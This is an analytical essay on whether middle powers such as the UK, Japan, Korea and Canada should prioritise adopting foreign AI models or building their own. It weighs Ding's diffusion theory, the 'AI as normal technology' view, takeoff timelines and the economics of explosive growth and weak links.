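# How expectations of transformative AI change the case for adoption-first national strategy

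## The choice between adopting AI and building it

Middle powers, such as the UK, Japan, Korea and Canada, are countries with real economic or diplomatic weight that lack the resources of the United States or China. American and Chinese companies make the frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and other countries buy them, borrow them or go without. A middle-power government must therefore decide how much of a fixed AI budget to spend on spreading the use of AI through firms, hospitals and ministries, and how much to spend on making advanced models.

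The choice between building AI and adopting it is hard to avoid because a single frontier model could use up much of a budget like Germany's. The German federal AI package, which also has to pay for training workers, comes to €5 billion according to Chatham House, the London policy institute. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by someone who worked on the British government taskforce that turned down a national "BritGPT", estimates that a frontier model now costs billions to develop. The model would also become outdated quickly. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, followed Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2 after about ten weeks. Teaching people to use AI probably stays useful for longer, but it leaves the country dependent on somebody else's model.

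### Two strategies and the ground between them

An adoption-first strategy is a national policy of putting money and effort into using AI widely while buying or borrowing the models. Its aim is diffusion, the spread of a technology to users, firms and countries that did not invent it. A frontier-building strategy is a national or allied policy of training models meant to match the best in the world.

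Most real policies combine adopting AI with building it. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with enough computers can run it. This gives a government several options besides paying a foreign company for access, and they differ mainly in what outsiders could still withhold.

| What the country does | Who trained the model | What outsiders could still withhold |
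|---|---|---|
| Pays for access to a foreign company's closed model | The foreign company | The model itself, at short notice |
| Hosts that closed model in a data centre on its own soil | The foreign company | The licence to run it, and later versions |
| Runs an open-weight model on domestic computers | A foreign developer | Later versions, and new chips |
| Adapts an open-weight model by training it further on local data | A foreign developer, with local additions | Later versions to build on, and new chips |
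| Trains its own model, weaker than the best | A domestic lab | New chips |
| Trains a model meant to match the best | A domestic or allied lab | New chips |

A policy is still a form of adoption if a foreign developer did the expensive training. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, for example, built its Arabic models on Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a hosting arrangement in which a middle power builds secure data centres with American developers in return for guaranteed access. Chatham House considers it much better to rely on foreign open models than on foreign closed ones, but still sees this as a form of dependence.

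Training a weaker national model is harder to classify. *Against Comparative Advantage* defends it as a fallback in case American access fails, but still gives priority to access to the American frontier. This makes it a hedge, which leaves a country somewhat worse off in the expected future but limits its losses in a worse one. Building frontier AI is a different strategy, though both are called "sovereign AI". Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any strategy that lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests.

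*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses compute, the computing power that goes into training and running AI models, to distinguish frontier labs from other domestic labs. It counts a country as an AI middle power if no developer headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in a Californian law. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general models, but their estimated compute is below that threshold. Compute is only a proxy for ability, but outsiders can estimate it. It is less useful for judging whether a government intends to build AI or adopt it. Canada, for example, is paying for public supercomputers that can train a Canadian model or run an American one.

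### AGI, transformative AI, explosive growth and decisive advantage

People who argue about middle powers often slide between four claims about the future, none of which implies the next.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. It also describes four alternative milestones: AI as good as people at AI research, at science in general, at all cognitive work, and at all work, including physical work. It suggests that AI might pass them in roughly that order, because progress has been fastest where success is easy to score. If so, AI could overtake human AI researchers inside a few American companies while the economy of Japan or Canada had changed little.

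Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI is defined by what a system can do, so it could exist, at least for a while, without transforming the world. For example, a model might be able to do all of a solicitor's desk work but change little because the law still required a human signature and the firm's records were too disorganised for the model to use. Governments might also hold automation back to protect jobs and tax revenue, as Negele and colleagues point out.

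Explosive growth is economic growth many times faster than any seen so far, with output doubling in a few years or less. At 3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years; at 10 per cent, roughly China's pace over three decades, in a little over seven; and at 26 per cent, in three. A transformation can happen with much slower growth. The Industrial Revolution remade Britain over several generations while annual growth stayed in the low single digits.

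Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Explosive growth could happen without one. If the United States, China and a dozen other countries all had similar models and all grew by 30 per cent a year, with nuclear deterrents intact, none of them could dominate the others.

AI could also affect military power before it speeds up economic growth. Some of the analysts reviewed by Negele and colleagues expect automated research to produce weapons that rivals would have no time to adapt to, though the review notes that such "wonderweapons" have been rare in history.

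A middle power can lose a great deal even if no one holds a decisive advantage. If its economy grows at 3 per cent a year while another country's grows at 30 per cent, within ten years it will shrink to about a tenth of its former size relative to the other.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a given level. Takeoff speed is how fast AI and its effects advance once it reaches roughly human level. A government can be confident about one and have no idea about the other. If AGI arrived in 2028 and its effects spread slowly, a middle power would have little time to prepare but many years to adjust. Arrival in 2040 would give it well over a decade to prepare, but if the effects then spread within months, it would have almost no time to react.

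Negele and colleagues consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, with some chance of an earlier date. They also report the opposing argument that today's systems may need several fundamental advances before they reach AGI. Their review includes nothing published after November 2025.

The main argument for a fast takeoff is that AI may speed up AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. Negele and colleagues cite one theoretical estimate of a 40 per cent chance that this feedback loop could compress three years of progress into four months. There is less direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the company's scores on its own benchmark index had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since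 October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive proof. Readers can check only some of its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. AI therefore seems to be speeding up AI research already, but with people still involved.

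As of December 2026, American companies make the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index that Raschka (2026) used to compare models over time in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first among the newest models on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the best closed model of 93 days earlier; the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months. Raschka counts from public releases, so the gap to the laboratories' private models may be longer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, where AGI means matching most human experts at most intellectual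 tasks that a person can do with a computer. METR's tests show exponential progress on work that a computer can check, such as coding, and much weaker results on work that takes judgment; METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

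A lag of three or four months is small for many purposes. How much it matters depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. The term comes from *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), which combines the premium with the speed of progress to outline four possible worlds. The premium is already slight for much everyday work. Kan and colleagues remark that many tasks cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2.

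But a lag matters more in a faster takeoff. If three years of progress did fit into four months, AI would be advancing nine times as fast as now, and a country three months behind would be missing 27 months of progress at today's pace.

### The disagreement as a conditional

AI may behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which many industries can use and which keep improving. If so, countries that adopt it quickly should do well whoever invents it, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's theory of technology and national power would suggest. If AI instead brings explosive growth or a decisive strategic advantage, countries without frontier models may fall permanently behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that this could happen to Europe, Japan and others, leaving them "irretrievably behind".

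Both conditionals could be true. Much of the disagreement is about which one's condition will be met, and experts differ widely on that. Negele and colleagues compare the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add a total of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years with forecasts of growth well above 10 per cent every year.

Some people who expect AI to bring an enormous transformation still recommend adoption. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, describes AI as the greatest change in human affairs since the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps greater, yet tells middle powers to stop trying to win a race they were never going to win. *Import Imperatives*, by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, similarly argues that having weaker AI than an adversary is a security deficit no country can accept, and that middle powers should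 import frontier AI because they cannot build it.

Four premises separate the positions more finely than the question of how big AI will be:

1. Access stays open. Middle powers can go on using the best models, or models close enough to the best, on terms they can live with.
2. Lags can be made up. A country that falls behind, in its models or in their use, can catch up later without lasting loss.
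3. Users keep much of the gain. The countries that apply AI, and not only those that sell it, end up with a large share of what it produces.
4. Building is a feasible alternative. A middle power, alone or with allies, could train a model that matches the best and keep it there.

Open access depends on politics as much as on commerce. The US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, though it later relented. A supplier can also slow customers down or ration their use without cutting them off. The strongest bargaining asset a middle power can have is a chokepoint, a supply-chain step that few can perform and others cannot quickly replace. Chatham House suggests trading specialised capabilities for long-term access, or committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for a guarantee.

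How much a lag matters depends on what the AI is for. A hospital in Leeds loses nothing when a hospital in Boston gets a slightly better model, but a bank may lose a lot if an attacker has a better model than it does. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes roughly this distinction: models close to the frontier are enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, except certain military tasks. Adopters that rely on open-weight models are further behind than usual in cyber capabilities, where rivals compete directly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag there at six to seven months, against four months overall. One way for followers to catch up is distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, but the leading companies are trying to stop it.

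Forethought argues that countries outside the United States should receive a significant part of the economic surplus from AI, provided they can use the models, because they hold most of the complementary inputs. These are the things AI needs to produce anything of value, such as factories or customers. Leicht expects close to the opposite by default. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a podcast interview, he describes the prospect for countries without frontier models as "the worst of both worlds" and says the gap compounds. How the gains are divided depends heavily on competition among sellers. Several companies with near-equal models will drive the price down, whereas a single company with a long lead could charge customers most of what its model is worth to them.

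If access closed, lags became entrenched and profits flowed abroad, adoption-first would have failed, but building would be the better policy only if it were feasible. Europe starts from a poor position. Negele and colleagues find that it hosts 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Those who favour building can point to Korea's success in steel. *Against Comparative Advantage* recalls that in 1969 the World Bank advised Korea against steelmaking, for which the country had neither the ore nor the capital, and that by 1981 the Bank was describing the Korean company POSCO as the world's most efficient producer. However, steelmaking was a mature technology, and the best Japanese mills were not being overtaken every few months, as leading AI models are.

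## The case for adoption if AI is a normal technology

A country that cannot keep up with frontier AI development may do better not to compete in it. A statement that WiredGov published in February 2026 recommends that the UK and Canada leave that race and win the "deployment race" instead. It proposes using narrow AI applications across the economy and the armed forces, for example to save labour on farms, make shipyards more productive and widen access to personalised healthcare. It includes safety in this strategy because people will not adopt systems they distrust. The statement weighs using AI at scale against having "a slightly more powerful model", and its argument depends heavily on the difference in power being slight.

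Most of the support for adoption-first strategy comes from two works. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that used new technology most widely, whether or not they had invented it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did.

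Ding wants to know which great power comes out on top, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how any society should absorb AI. Neither work amounts to a strategy for Japan or Canada. Turning them into one takes roughly five premises:

1. Most of AI's economic value will come from using it across many industries, and not from selling it.
2. A country can get that value without having invented the technology.
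3. The gains will take decades to arrive, because organisations change slowly, so being a few months behind in models costs little.
4. Governments can speed up adoption, mainly by spreading skills.
5. Models good enough for most uses will stay available to countries that do not make them.

If all five hold, a middle power gains more by spending its money on adoption than on training models.

### Why using a technology can matter more than inventing it

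Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the view that countries rise by dominating the fastest-growing new industry of their time. On this view, Britain rose through cotton textiles and Germany through chemicals. As Ding explained the theory to The Wire China, such a country behaves like a firm with a popular new product. It has a few years to charge monopoly prices and must reinvest the profits before foreigners bring out their own version. A government that accepts the theory will back elite scientists and guard their inventions. Ding thinks China's leaders have drawn this lesson from history, and that it is the wrong one. His 2024 essay *The Innovation Fallacy*, adapted from the book, opens with Xi Jinping speaking in 2018 about the potential of "disruptive technological innovation" to change history.

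Ding argues that general-purpose technologies deliver their full benefits only after the industries that use them have changed around them, so the benefits come late and are spread across the economy. A country's share of them depends on diffusion, which depends less on star inventors than on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology into a brewery or a hospital. One of Ding's examples is Yuan Wenkai, a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who runs a logistics warehouse and has become an expert in automation.

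Ding uses patents and job adverts to show that AI belongs in this class. Inventors in a wider range of fields cite AI patents than cite biotechnology or blockchain patents, and many industries advertise for people who know AI. This is decent evidence of breadth, but it does not distinguish a technology that helps workers in every industry from one that could eventually replace them, since both would produce the same pattern of citations.

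The theory also gives some reason to expect users to keep much of the gain, because monopoly profits fade as rivals copy the product. But a firm that uses a closed model has to keep paying rent for it, unlike a factory owner who bought a dynamo once, so the firm can count on keeping its gain only while sellers compete.

Ding has since addressed AGI directly in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), arguing that American security circles wrongly imagine a sprint that the first country to reach AGI will win within a few years. Ding thinks the United States should train for a "diffusion marathon" instead. In an interview, the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says people who believe in the sprint expect the winner to gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. Ding rejects this picture based on the record of earlier general-purpose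 technologies. That record is a reason to doubt the sprint, but it is little help to a government that wants to know what to do if AGI does arrive and behaves differently, because Ding's theory assumes that AI is a general-purpose technology like the others.

### Three contests for economic leadership

Ding's historical evidence comes from three periods in which one country took or kept the lead in productivity.

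| Period | Technology that spread | Industry that drew attention, and its leader | Country that spread the technology furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1840 | Machinery made with cheap iron | Cotton textiles: Britain | Britain |
| 1870–1914 | Interchangeable parts, made with better machine tools | Chemicals: Germany | United States |
| 1960–2000 | The computer | Consumer electronics: Japan | United States |

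Ding attributes Britain's lead to having more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics, which they could pick up at mechanics' institutes and evening lectures. He plays down the role of famous British inventors such as James Watt. Cheap coal does not explain the lead either, since the Netherlands also had it by the time iron machinery took off and benefited less from it.

The American case matters most. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Ding recounts that Germany dominated world production of synthetic dyes, and the best American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates. But American schools such as MIT turned chemical processes into a general discipline, chemical engineering, which spread to food preservation, petroleum and other industries. Manufacturers similarly spread the use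 of interchangeable parts from rifles to sewing machines and bicycles. The United States overtook Britain in productivity, but Germany never did.

Japan is a cautionary example. Its firms took a commanding share of the world market in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, but Japanese businesses fell far behind American ones in using computers. Ding attributes this lag largely to a shortage of software engineers.

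Three cases are a small sample, and only one clearly shows a country getting ahead on other people's science. That was the United States before the First World War, which had a continent-sized market that Korea lacks. Britain pioneered much of the machinery that it spread, and American companies led the world in making computers as well as in using them. Japan's record shows that dominating a glamorous industry is not enough, but it does not show that a country can do without inventors. The same is true of the Soviet Union, an example Ding gave more recently to the South China Morning Post, which was a leader in electrical innovation but used electricity less widely than the United States.

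Other episodes fit the theory less well. The economist Paul Krugman argues that the productivity boom after the Second World War was not driven by any radical new technology, and that the productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. If the computer is the closest precedent for AI, the countries that adopt AI best might get only a decade or so of faster growth.

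How followers acquired the technology also matters. An American chemist could take a doctorate in Germany and go home, and nobody in Germany could take back what the chemist had learned. A Japanese bank that rents a closed American model has no comparable security. The nearest equivalent is an open-weight model, which nobody can take back, though it goes out of date. The American precedent therefore supports adopting technology that a country can keep, but it provides little evidence about adopting a service that a foreign supplier can switch off.

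### Why the gains may take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a "normal" technology is about the speed of its effects, not their size. Narayanan's keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He and Kapoor distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that people can use) and diffusion. They later split diffusion into two stages, in which early users learn to work with the products and then organisations, professions and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan thinks the last takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

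Electric power in factories is the standard example for both Ding and Narayanan. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. Later they used several electric motors, each driving a group of machines. The large gains came only when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the factory around the flow of work instead of the shafts. The change took about 40 years and also required new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws.

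Software engineers were among the first to adopt AI agents, so their work is a useful test of how much AI can speed up a job. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the job would take two-thirds as long. Engineers would then be 1.5 times as fast, which is a large gain for one profession but far less than tenfold.

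Unreliable AI also slows adoption. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might complete the same 70 per cent of its tasks correctly every time, so a firm could hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. If the failures were independent, a job with ten such steps would then succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

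The speed of AI adoption is disputed. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on a given day. About 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026.

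The American economy still looked ordinary in the spring of 2026, and for that reason Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the normal-technology account of jobs and growth. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, cite average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. This evidence counts against anyone who expected mass unemployment by now, but it does little to distinguish slow diffusion from a fast takeoff that has yet to start, since someone who expects explosive growth in 2030 would also expect ordinary statistics in 2026.

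Ding dates the present era of AI to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network, beat older methods at recognising images. In 2025 he expected no huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI fastest. A forty-year lag from 2012 would last until 2052. The lag may be shorter this time, as Ding cites work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts and concludes that it has shrunk "a little bit" from one technology to the next. But computers still took decades to show up in productivity figures, even though they needed far less new infrastructure than electricity did.

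### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI might be able to redesign the firms that adopt it, which electricity could not do for factories. An AI agent can rewrite a firm's software, draft its new procedures and train its staff, the kinds of work that slowed the spread of earlier technologies. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything that people can do, including managing other AIs. The proposed route is to pay people to let developers record them at work, then train the next model on the recordings. If that succeeds, deciding and delivering will speed up along with coding, and the limit of 1.5 will no longer apply.

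Narayanan replies that some delays have nothing to do with thinking. Clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and more computing won't make the patients respond sooner. He also replies that AI still struggles with open-ended tasks, as METR's tests also suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks that are easy to check. They asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

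That was on 10 November. Ten days later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In July Narayanan had said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great science, which now looks hard to defend. The point about checkable tasks holds up better, because a computer can check a proof, but it may be less reassuring than it seems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Narayanan partly agrees, since developers can measure a model's speed and efficiency, and AI might greatly improve both by itself.

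Reorganising a hospital in Osaka around AI would be slow, because the results take time to measure and the staff, the insurers and the health ministry all have a say. AI capabilities could therefore improve quickly while hospitals adopted them slowly, in Boston as well as Osaka. A middle power like Japan would then lose little ground in medicine, however good American models became.

New firms weaken this reassurance. A company that starts out with AI agents doing most of the work has no old routines to reform, and it could take customers from established companies that must change theirs. Narayanan regards a future in which AI owns and runs companies as dystopian and wants policy to prevent it. A middle power can ban such companies at home, but its exporters would still have to compete with foreign ones.

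### What would count against the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor have made their view hard to refute with news about AI models. They say in the guide that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it, because they never assumed that capabilities would stall. They even call their thesis almost tautological. But they also predict specifically that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

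The larger risk to their view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, treats this as the main point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks are outside the lab, but they concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it, and would then probably be wrong entirely. In the keynote, Narayanan defends the framework only "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. METR found that AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, with people still involved. That falls short of a discontinuity, but it is a step in the direction Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

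Researchers disagree widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent, that one will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but even his one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years is uncomfortably high for a strategy that depends on there being no explosion, or on bottlenecks limiting its effects.

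The two predictions about forecasting and persuasion are not much use to a finance ministry as warning signs. A better sign would be large, ordinary organisations finishing in two or three years the kind of reorganisation that took factories forty years. Rapid growth in chatbot accounts would not be a warning sign.

### What governments can do to speed adoption

Skills are the main policy lever in Ding's theory, so Ding describes education as a form of industrial policy. Training many competent engineers matters more than the record of the best few universities. Strong competition, common technical standards, and close ties between universities and industry also help. So does local freedom to experiment, because a central plan from a few years ago might have backed computer vision just before language models overtook it.

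Some evidence suggests that the bottleneck lies within countries. Ding cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that leading firms in different countries were adopting innovations with less and less delay, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies had grown. A big German carmaker may keep pace with Detroit without help, but its small suppliers may need a lot, so an adoption budget could do the most good there.

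A country's ability to adopt AI is hard to measure, and assessments of China disagree. Ding told the US Senate, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), that China is far from being a scientific and technological superpower when judged by diffusion. Ding counts 159 American universities with at least one researcher who has published at an established AI conference, against 29 in China. China ranks around the top ten worldwide on indicators of innovation but closer to fortieth on indicators of diffusion, and it trails the United States in cloud computing and industrial software. According to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), however, China may be years ahead in deployment, with AI already at work in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding suspects that some such announcements, including those about hospitals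 using the Chinese model DeepSeek, are publicity. Both could be partly right, because Ding measures the conditions for adoption while the Stimson Center looks at installations. Neither measures how much AI has raised Chinese workers' output.

Middle powers have one clear advantage in that rich countries generally adopt new technology faster. Ding is fairly optimistic about Europe, which can do well without technology giants if it adopts AI faster and more intensively than others. Over the long run, careful regulation might even help by building trust. But Ding admits to not having reviewed all of the European data, and is optimistic only about productivity. Europe also has to weigh its autonomy and whether the United States is a reliable partner.

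Wealth does not guarantee adoption, as Japan's experience with computers shows. Governments can also hold adoption back. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious. A ministry that cannot replace its own computer systems will struggle to lead a national adoption programme, however much it spends.

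It is not even clear which skills schools should teach, because the two leading sources of support for adoption imply rather different curricula. Ding wants more people with average ability in AI engineering. Narayanan expects AI to take over a growing share of technical work, because people can easily check the results. He expects human effort to move towards judgement, knowledge of a particular field and the evaluation of AI systems. If Narayanan is right, a country that trains 100,000 programmers could find that it needed nurses, lawyers and production managers who can tell when an AI system is wrong.

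In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Resilience here means being able to react quickly to unforeseen harms, rather than relying on predictions or trying to prevent all harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to avoid drastic measures that assume superintelligence is coming. They and Bommasani want to reform the institutions that slow diffusion. In medicine, for example, they ask how regulators could speed up drug trials and whether computer simulation could replace some testing.

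Narayanan also rejects the idea that the first country to reach an AI milestone will get the economic rewards, because the potential already exists and realizing it depends on how people use AI. The advice is closer to adoption-first than to frontier-building, but it leaves open how much a middle power should spend on its own fallback model.

### Good-enough models and the security exception

Adoption-first also depends on a steady supply of capable models, which Narayanan and Kapoor largely take for granted. With Bommasani, they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They argue in their May 2026 essay that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months, because the core techniques are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They therefore argue against relying on keeping dangerous models out of circulation.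 This rapid catch-up is mostly good for Canada or Korea, provided that the developers who catch up keep publishing their models and Washington does not suspend access again, as it did in June 2026.

Security is the exception. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from attackers, who can cause harm without first reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator. Thompson accepts their account of the economy but thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments should strengthen defences across society instead. The more widely a middle power's hospitals, banks and power companies use AI, the more there is to attack, so the country may need frontier models for cyber defence well before it needs them in its offices.

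## Explosive growth and whether one country could pull away

The case for an adoption-first strategy depends on having time, because even a short delay does serious harm if output starts to double every few years. But a middle power falls hopelessly behind only if AI causes explosive growth and that growth also stays mostly inside one country. Economists have modelled explosive growth in detail but have paid much less attention to where it would happen.

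### How growth could feed on itself

A country can turn its output into more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the one before. This is why saving more does not make an economy grow faster forever. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this limit, because the country could buy chips and robots and spend what they produced on more of them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, treats this rapid expansion of the combined human and AI workforce as the core of the case for explosive growth.

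Much of the later debate starts from the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). The model divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do. If machines can do all of them, output is the number of machines multiplied by what each one produces. Suppose that each machine produces goods worth as much as itself every year, that a fifth of output goes into new machines, and that 5 per cent of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 15 per cent a year. If engineers make the machines twice as productive, it grows by 35 per cent a year, and growth keeps rising for as long as technology improves.

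Automating research strengthens the effect, because better technology then helps to find still better technology. In the simplest version of the equation, output reaches infinity on a definite date. In reality some physical limit would stop it first, but growth could be extraordinarily fast before then. In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

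Explosive growth may not require full automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simulation, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. The simulation is deliberately simple, so it is better evidence that the loops could be strong than that growth will explode within six years.

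### The tasks that machines cannot do

Aghion and colleagues also give the main reason to doubt explosive growth, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. When one part of an economy becomes very productive, its products become cheap, and people spend a larger share of their money on whatever is still hard to make. Growth may therefore depend less on what AI does very well than on what it can barely improve. Computers do arithmetic about a hundred billion times as fast as they did in the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up. Power stations, by contrast, have improved only modestly because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency.

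Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this problem, which they call "weak links", in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Suppose machines become infinitely good at a share s of the economy's work and nothing else changes. Output then rises to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its old level, where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and count all cognitive work as a third of the economy. Infinitely productive cognitive work would then give a one-time gain in GDP of less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5 the gain would be 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows very precisely.

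Jones and Tonetti also look for weak links in American history. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their existing machines went on improving, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement", and the results are sensitive to its answers. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation twofold, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

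Jones and Tonetti forecast two quite different futures. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, average income in 2060 will be only 13 per cent above its present trend. If all machines start to improve as fast as computers have, growth will pass 6 per cent by 2030, approach 10 per cent by 2040 and explode before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from a draft they label preliminary. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Jones has since presented a fastest scenario with 13 per cent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes. Even in the sceptics' fast scenario, growth would be faster than during China's long boom.

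Whether the weak links are permanent matters more than how many there are today. If people always had to do 5 per cent of tasks, such as rewiring old buildings or running kindergarten classes, infinite automation of everything else would multiply output by about 3.6 with σ at 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines eventually learned those tasks too, growth could explode. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation*, a theoretical paper from June 2026, machines eventually take over every task, even when tasks depend heavily on one another. That could still take a long time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

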